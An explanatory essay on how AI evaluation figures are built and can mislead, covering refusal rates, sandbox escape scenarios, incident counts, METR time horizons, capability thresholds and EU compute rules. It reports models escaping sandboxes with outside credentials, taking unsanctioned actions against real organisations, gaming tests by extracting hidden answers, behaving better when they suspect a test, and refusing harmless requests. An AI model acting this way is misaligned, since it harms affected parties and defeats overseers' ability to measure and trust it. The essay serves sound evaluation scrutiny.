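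The 85% figure seems most sensible if the purpose is to prevent harm, because a safe redirection gives the user nothing dangerous. Partial compliance is harder to classify because half of a recipe may be useless or may contain what the user was missing.

XSTest, a 2023 benchmark by Röttger and colleagues, includes 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a Python process. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of these and partly refused another 22%, so its rate of wrongful refusal was either 38% or 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

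The refusal rate can also depend on when the tester stops. In a test reported in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), journalists posed as New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, one of which only added that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates who matched the voter's politics. The refusal rate was 100% on the first message and 20% by the end. Researchers who reviewed the chats call these "leaky refusals". Arguably, though, a list of the most left-leaning candidates isn't a recommendation when the user asked for exactly that, in which case the chatbots had nothing to refuse.

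### Trading one error for the other

A developer can always improve the refusal rate on harmful requests by refusing more of everything. Many safeguards use a filter that gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. These invented figures show what moving the threshold does to 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
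|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98 of 100 | 7,992 of 99,900 (8%) |
| Lenient | 90 of 100 | 1,998 of 99,900 (2%) |

The lenient threshold cuts the total number of blocks by 74%, which a company could advertise as a large improvement for users. It also lets through ten harmful requests instead of two. The strict filter's "false positive rate" could mean the share of harmless requests it blocks, which is 8%, or the share of its blocks that are mistakes, which is 99% because harmful requests are so rare.

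Anthropic's launch figures for Fable 5.2 need both rates for this reason. Help Net Security reports that, in early testing, the model's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's did, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. A better filter could explain the fall, but so could a higher threshold for blocking or a change in what users asked for. The number of blocks therefore can't support Anthropic's more important claim that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

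Even when both rates are reported, someone has to decide which requests should have been refused. Some of the safeguard scores in Anthropic's safety report for the 5.2 models were slightly worse than before. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi suspects that Fable was often right and the grading rubric wrong. That is only a suspicion, but the judge errors that distort attack success rates can just as easily cause a sensible answer to be marked as a failure.

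### What a scenario is

To measure misbehaviour, an evaluator has to put the model in a scenario where it could misbehave. A scenario usually includes a task, a simulated environment and some temptation. The misbehaviour rate depends heavily on how strong the temptation is.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, which it had deliberately weakened. Most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping. According to Help Net Security, these were the shares of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

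| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% |

The 3.1% doesn't estimate how often the model would break out in ordinary use, where it rarely has a reason to. If Anthropic had added 1,800 scenarios that the model could solve without breaking out, the rate might have halved with no change in the model. The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same scenarios. With one run of each scenario, the standard error on 3.1% is about 0.4 points, so Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are effectively tied, but chance can't explain the fall from 21%.

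As with attack success rates, the 3.1% would overstate how often a single run ends in an escape if Anthropic ran each scenario several times and counted it as an escape when any run escaped.

Using outside credentials or files is a narrow behaviour that a program can check for, but other measures are broader. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the launch announcement from June, described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. That assessment covered both deception by the model and cooperation with a user's misuse, which are different faults. The 39% in the table above is also for Mythos 5. Both results can be correct, because one comes from a broad audit and the other from a test built around one kind of opportunity to misbehave.

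Developers also report rates from monitoring, which look much lower. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions aimed at completing the user's task occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long task can involve hundreds. If one completion in 10,000 contained such an action and a task took 200 completions, up to 2% of tasks would be affected. The 21% and the 0.01% for this model are compatible because they cover different behaviours in different situations and use different units.

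### Counting incidents

In the summer of 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a hacking exercise, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. It defines these as actions beyond the evaluation's intended scope. The actions affected real people and organisations.

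The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across the whole exercise, which also included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A headline could therefore have used 19 actions, 8% of all runs or 21% of Mythos 5's runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but AISI didn't present this as a comparison, and The Hacker News points out that nobody has shown that the two models faced matching conditions. AISI also warned against treating the 19 actions as independent breaches, since a single Mythos 5 agent took most of them. Counting runs is better for that reason, but Mythos 5 had only 43 runs, so the 95% interval around 21% is wide, from about 11% to 35%.

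A much larger denominator isn't necessarily better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of runs) and the fourth among transcripts that search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as severe.

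Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The wider search is good evidence that Anthropic didn't miss many similar cases, but it didn't make the models safer. Most of the added transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything. A meaningful rate would divide by the number of runs in which the model had internet access and a target. All four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner, whose set-up had been left connected to the internet by mistake.

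### When the model suspects a test

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. A low misbehaviour rate could therefore be partly due to models behaving better when they suspect a test.

In its audits, Anthropic tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affected a model's choices, by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that this awareness had shaped a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of which way those choices changed, or by how much.

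If suspicion was as common in the sandbox scenarios as in the audits, a suspicious model never escaped, and the scenarios were otherwise alike, the 3.1% rate would have been roughly 5.4% without suspicion (3.1 ÷ 0.57). The same correction would raise Mythos 5.1's rate from 21% to about 32%, so the newer model would still look much better. Suspicion would have to have prevented escapes in about 85% of scenarios to explain the whole difference between 3.1% and 21%.

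That can't be ruled out. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes a company risk report which accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. There is also some direct evidence that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line which explained that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

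| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The work covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But one sentence produced a fivefold fall, which is a good reason to treat 3.1% as a result for those scenarios and not as an upper limit on the model's behaviour elsewhere.

A model that suspects it is being tested could also misbehave more often. In the four break-ins, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, and a model that believes this has less reason to refrain from breaking in.

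### The voting-answer test

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) tested how seven chatbots and AI search tools answered voters' questions. NPR reports several error rates from the October data:

| What counts as an error | Questions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or inaccurate | Voting logistics | 13.9% |
| An error that could mislead a voter | Voting logistics | 5.9% |
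| At least one clear factual error | All | 5.1% |
| A clear error or a misleading claim | All | 10.9% |

The 13.9% also combines products with very different error rates. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If every product got the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones, which could keep somebody from voting.

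Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of the test through a developer interface (API), where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website in a separate internal study and found similar results.

The objection is reasonable in principle, because companies do add election features to their apps. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), for instance, announced that ChatGPT would display voting information from a partner organisation, and a test through an API could easily miss that. But Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been inactive, which does not show that the website would have given the right deadlines. IFPG's reply seems stronger because it addresses the right question, though outsiders cannot easily check an internal study. Publishing the paired answers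 would settle most of the dispute.

AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) described a workshop that queried five models through their APIs, and noted that this doesn't exactly match how people use chatbots. Participants rated more than half of the responses inaccurate.

Two other tests from 2026 produced much higher headline rates than IFPG's, mostly because they counted more kinds of answer as failures. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI found that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) classed 29% of responses to its general English-language prompts as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those were only incomplete or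 unclear. Inaccurate and outdated answers made up 12% of all responses to these prompts, which is close to IFPG's 13.9%, though the questions differed.

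## Time horizons and company capability thresholds

All of these error rates depend on how hard the questions were. METR's time horizon puts difficulty on a common scale, the time a person would need for the task. But it is estimated with a statistical model, which leaves more choices open than a simple percentage does. AI companies face similar choices when they decide whether they have reached a threshold in their own safety policies.

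### From human hours to a horizon

METR calculates the horizon in four steps:

1. It assembles about 230 tasks in research and software engineering, which take people anything from a second to over 20 hours.
2. It times people on the tasks and takes the geometric mean, so times of 2 and 8 hours give 4 hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time.
3. The model attempts each task, usually eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.
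4. METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t.

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since a task with t = h gives 1/2, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. (METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.) Setting the chance of success to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

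p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. For a 10% success rate it is 9. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours could therefore have very different horizons at other success rates:

| Slope b | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | 10% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 hours | 10 hours | 90 hours |
| 0.6 | About 1 hour | 10 hours | About 390 hours |

The model with the shallower slope is less reliable on short tasks but more likely to finish very long ones. The 80% horizon, or an even stricter one, is more relevant to somebody who plans to let a model work unattended. The 10% horizon may be more relevant to somebody worried about misuse by a person who can keep retrying. However, these 10% figures are extrapolations, because none of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours. A slope of 0.6 is realistic, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours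 and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies almost exactly that slope.

A horizon also differs from how long a model can keep running. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours. At about the same time, METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at around 5 hours.

### Changed estimates for unchanged models

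In January 2026, METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly to fix unclear descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to cheat on. It then estimated the horizons of 14 existing models again:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
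| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Because old models went down and new ones went up, the trend got steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, which is roughly the reduction in the doubling time. One could equally say that the number of doublings per year rose by 26%, or that the horizon now grows 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. (The two trends also cover slightly different sets of models.)

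METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but it attributes most of the movement in its estimates to the new tasks and random noise. It believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changes the quantity it is estimating, although the metric kept its name. That change seems acceptable in exchange for better tasks, as long as nobody compares an old estimate for one model with a new estimate for another.

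On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. The software had included regularization, in this case a penalty that grew with the square of the slope b, which made every curve too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a curve that is too shallow falls to 50% at too long a task length. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

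A METR researcher then tested how much other reasonable choices would matter:

| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A different type of curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models | Up by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | Opus 4.6 down 40%, most others within 5–10% | Down for most recent models |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models | Little change |
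| Correction for errors in the human times | Down about 30% for the best models | Up about 20% |

The last row is very uncertain, and the researcher can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60% in the 50% horizon. The human times are noisy. About 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length, and researchers' guesses are less accurate. The tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the models that solve them.

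The choice of curve can make a model's 50% time horizon fall when its results improve. If METR replaces all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very short task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower and push the 50% point outwards. The same change almost doubles the 80% horizon, which makes more sense.

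Combining changes has a larger effect. Using only private tasks and correcting for errors in the human times lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the original estimate. Most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, but METR doesn't seem to have picked its method for the results it gives, because it chose the method before these models existed and published the alternatives itself. The researcher considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices. It often changes estimates by a factor of two in either direction, which gives a range of 6 to 24 hours for a 12-hour estimate.

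### When the model cheats

The estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 varied much more than this. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold.

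| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, because METR had no data for several of the long tasks once it excluded the cheating runs. The last estimate is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

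In a hypothetical example, a model attempts a task eight times, solving it honestly twice, failing honestly once and cheating five times. Its success rate is 25% (2 of 8) if cheating counts as failure, 67% (2 of 3) if the attempts with cheating are excluded, and 88% (7 of 8) if cheating counts as success.

Counting cheating as failure is the best rule for judging reliability, because an exploit that fools the tests doesn't give users the working software they asked for. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this rule puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

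None of the three treatments measures ability well. The standard rule underestimates a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Excluding the cheating runs assumes that the model would otherwise have succeeded on them as often as on the rest, which is doubtful if it mostly cheats when it gets stuck. A better approach would be to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, perhaps with clearer instructions, since METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat.

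Risk assessments should report the rate of cheating separately. A model that breaks into its test environment has shown that it has a worrying skill and will sometimes use it, but finding an exploit doesn't show that it could complete a 20-hour research project. Counting cheating as success gives a rough upper limit on the horizon. A low limit would have been reassuring, but 270 hours rules out very little. All three figures depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, because an undetected exploit counts as a success under every scoring rule.

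METR trusted none of the three figures, so it relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

### Could a developer game the horizon?

A model can cheat without any bad intent from its developer, but a developer who wanted a longer time horizon could also train on the tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR asks developers not to train on them.

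Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when the public tasks are excluded, and RE-Bench accounts for almost all of the difference. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. When METR asked about this, Anthropic replied that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised information about RE-Bench. The METR researcher adds that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this type of task, and suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

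That explanation is reasonable, though it relies partly on Anthropic's word. Publishing the private-only estimate next to the main one for every model would reduce the need to trust the developer.

A developer could also train heavily on work that resembles METR's longest tasks without seeing the tasks themselves. The January suite had only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. METR acknowledged that it needed more long tasks and that the update had shown the importance of defining which population of tasks the suite represents. Until METR defines that population, it is hard to tell whether a model has improved at long tasks in general or only at these 31.

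In theory, a developer could lengthen a model's 50% horizon by making it fail a few very easy tasks, given what happened when METR removed such failures from Opus 4.6's results. This would shorten the 80% horizon, so anyone who looked at both would notice something strange. Using the same slope for every model would remove most of the incentive. The shared slope also predicted results on unseen tasks better than any other curve the METR researcher tried.

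A time horizon measures what a model can do alone. Even if nobody could game it, it would not show how much the model speeds up the people building the next one, which is a company's most pressing question. According to The Decoder, METR's newer "expenditure horizon" has the same limitation, and measuring the speedup properly would require a controlled experiment on researchers working with and without AI.

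### A fivefold threshold at OpenAI

Leading AI developers have safety frameworks, which are policies that name dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do when its models reach them. (Some laws use the amount of computing that went into training a model instead.)

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, which METR was still applying in June 2026, a model reaches the threshold when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI accepts as a sign of this either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a "generational" improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, sped up to about four weeks.

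The number is less precise than it looks because a generation has no fixed length. About 19 weeks passed between the full release of o1 in December 2024 and the release of o3, and a fifth of that is roughly the four weeks OpenAI gives. Counting from the preview of o1 in September gives 31 weeks, a fifth of which is about six. "Superhuman" is even less definite, because an agent might be better than human scientists at running experiments but worse at deciding which ones are worth running.

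This mattered little for GPT-5.6 Sol, because a very rough measurement is enough when a model is far from a threshold. METR believed the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the threshold, even though METR's own horizon estimates were unusable.

### A twofold threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold is lower, and by 2026 the company was close enough to it for the wording to matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have "at baseline". The second way also requires that automated research plausibly accounts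 for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend would likely lead to even greater acceleration.

Several of these terms allow more than one measurement:

- Progress. METR's main public evidence uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. A different mix of benchmarks could give a different pace.
- The baseline. The policy compares the current pace both with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose an index now rises 24 points a year, the expected pace was 10 and the fastest was 14. Progress is then 2.4 times as fast on one comparison and 1.7 times on the other. Requiring both closes off the easier comparison, but somebody still has to decide how long "extended" is.
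- The models. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included recent internal models.
- The part due to AI. METR's best guess, according to Rodriguez, is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The policy counts the whole 1.9, as long as AI's part is "substantial".

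Anthropic's policy also warns that doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to work about 10 times as fast to double progress. Growth in computing power drives part of the progress, so researchers would have to find better methods perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. They also need computing power for their experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

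Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is compatible with a doubling of progress. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree with him. A company that measured code or productivity would probably have declared a doubling well before one that measured progress.

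### How Anthropic decided

In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold, because its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". In its 5 November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report.

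Anthropic's statement was literally true, because 1.97 is less than 2, but no available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. It put the acceleration on the benchmark index at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. Cotra read the October evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

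Anthropic's public position changed in just over two weeks. Its investor prospectus, filed on 26 October, said that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. An amended version said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, the safety report for Mythos 5.2 said that this model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, a second amendment to the prospectus said that Anthropic had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

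The last two statements don't contradict each other, as Zinner points out, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. Relying on expectations is also sensible. Benchmarks reveal a faster pace only after the research has happened, so a company that waits for them will act late. But forecasts leave even more open choices than measurements do. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and it had METR redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the decision. (What outside evaluators should be allowed to see and publish is a separate question.)

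Anthropic had incentives both for and against making the announcement. It brings the company extra work, since the policy's plans for this stage include recording critical AI development activity and using AI to look for security threats and concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. But investors may well like to hear that a company's research is speeding up, so the extra work alone doesn't make the announcement especially credible.

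Anthropic can also change the threshold itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but says that they don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it might well have had to say that they met the threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic chose it for the result. Still, reporting the result under both wordings would have shown readers how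 much the change affected it.

### METR's October review

In October, METR published its review of another part of the same risk report, on whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that nobody gave them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is fairly light and is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions.

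According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. This is only partly reassuring, because a questionable method can give the right answer while the risk is low but miss a later increase.

Anthropic's case for low risk depends partly on what its models can't do. Its first claim is that they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", but it lists the possibility that these are stronger than it believes as a limitation of the argument. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR could not produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register capability gains. If capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before, any claim about what the models can't do will need checking about twice as often.

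## Numbers written into law

A company can't reword a threshold in law the way Anthropic could reword its own weapons threshold between two risk reports. But the company that the law regulates is usually still the one that calculates the number the law refers to, as with vehicle emissions.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing large-scale risks, testing the model against attacks and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26.

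Guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025 call compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but one that developers can estimate fairly easily. The usual estimate for a large language model is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens comes to

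6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24

That is 4% below the EU's line. If the developer spends another 10^24 operations on the model, the guidelines put it above or below the line depending on what the operations were for:

| Use of the extra 10^24 operations | Total that counts | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that updates the model | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | 1.06 × 10^25 | Yes |
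| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Training a separate model to score the main model's answers | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Safety tests, or failed experiments | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |

The Commission leaves out public data because a developer may not be able to tell it from other text on the internet. A developer just above the threshold could therefore get below it by publishing the data it generated, though its rivals could then use the data too.

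Distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one, leaves a larger gap because the compute that went into the stronger model doesn't count. A model that used 4 × 10^24 operations to learn from one trained with 5 × 10^25 is well below the threshold, even though much of its ability comes from a model far above it.

California's law counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It doesn't mention compute used to generate training data, so a developer close to the threshold of 10^26 operations could reasonably argue for or against including it.

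The EU guidelines also let developers choose how to make the estimate. They can use the architecture of the model, as above, or the hardware:

Compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

Suppose a developer runs 8,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. The total is 8.2 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation and 1.03 × 10^25 at 50%. The developer may have to notify the Commission before training, when it can only forecast utilisation, because the logs that record it don't exist until the chips have run.

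One of the Commission's own examples suggests that the two methods can give very different results. The guidelines estimate the compute of eight small models to justify a lower threshold, 10^23, above which a model normally counts as general-purpose. For one model with a billion parameters, they use the hardware method, assume 50% utilisation and get 6.5 × 10^23. The other formula would give that figure only if the model had been trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model on the list. The guidelines don't give its token count, but the chips were probably used much less than the Commission assumed, or the recorded hours included other work.

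An estimate is acceptable if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. The true value behind a reported 9.6 × 10^24 could therefore be as high as 1.25 × 10^25, and any report above about 7.7 × 10^24 could belong to a model over the 10^25 threshold. On a literal reading, a developer whose two methods gave 9 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25 could report the lower figure, although it would have to document its method and assumptions.

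The Commission considers a complete list of what counts unfeasible because training methods vary so much and change so fast, and it allows the 30% margin because developers may have to estimate before training is finished. Both reasons seem sound, but requiring developers to report the higher of two reasonable estimates would still have removed most of the temptation to choose the lower one.

There is no public evidence that any developer has used these choices to stay below the threshold. Doing so would offer limited protection, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The largest models are presumably far above the threshold by any method, so the choices matter mainly to developers whose models are near it.

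Companies that modify somebody else's model face a separate compute test. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, such a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a company could use 9 × 10^24 on changes without reaching that threshold, nearly as many as it took to train the whole model in the first example.

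The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies to its questions about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The article notes that these questions don't establish that anyone broke the law.

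The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported in February that a review of the threshold was among the year's priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to an update. Experts and EU governments had asked for one because the number dates from 2023 and tens of models were about to pass it. A higher threshold would cover fewer models, but developers near the new line would have the same choices.

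### Declared accuracy

The AI Act requires a different kind of number, an accuracy level, for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, law enforcement or medical devices. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must ensure an "appropriate level of accuracy" and state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

The Act doesn't set a minimum or name a metric. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers choose the metrics themselves and have to justify them in their technical documentation. In most cases, providers also assess their own compliance.

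Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program which always answers "no" could do about as well. Suppose 200 people in 100,000 have it, and compare that program with one that finds 180 of them but also raises 5,000 false alarms:

| Metric | Always answers "no" | Finds 180 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
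| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 0% | 90% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are right) | No alarms | 3.5% |
| Balanced accuracy (average for the sick and the healthy) | 50% | 92.5% |

The useless program scores best on plain accuracy. A provider would probably struggle to justify that metric here, so the duty to give reasons has some value. But even a sensible provider has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed cancer, which no formula can settle.

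Providers also have choices about test data. If a provider has several photographs of each patient, it can divide them between training and testing by photograph or by patient. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that dividing by patient better shows how the system will perform on new people, but makes it harder to balance the test set for other image features. The Act requires documentation of accuracy for particular groups of people, but it doesn't explicitly require providers to report recall and precision separately, so a single combined score can hide which kind of error a system makes.

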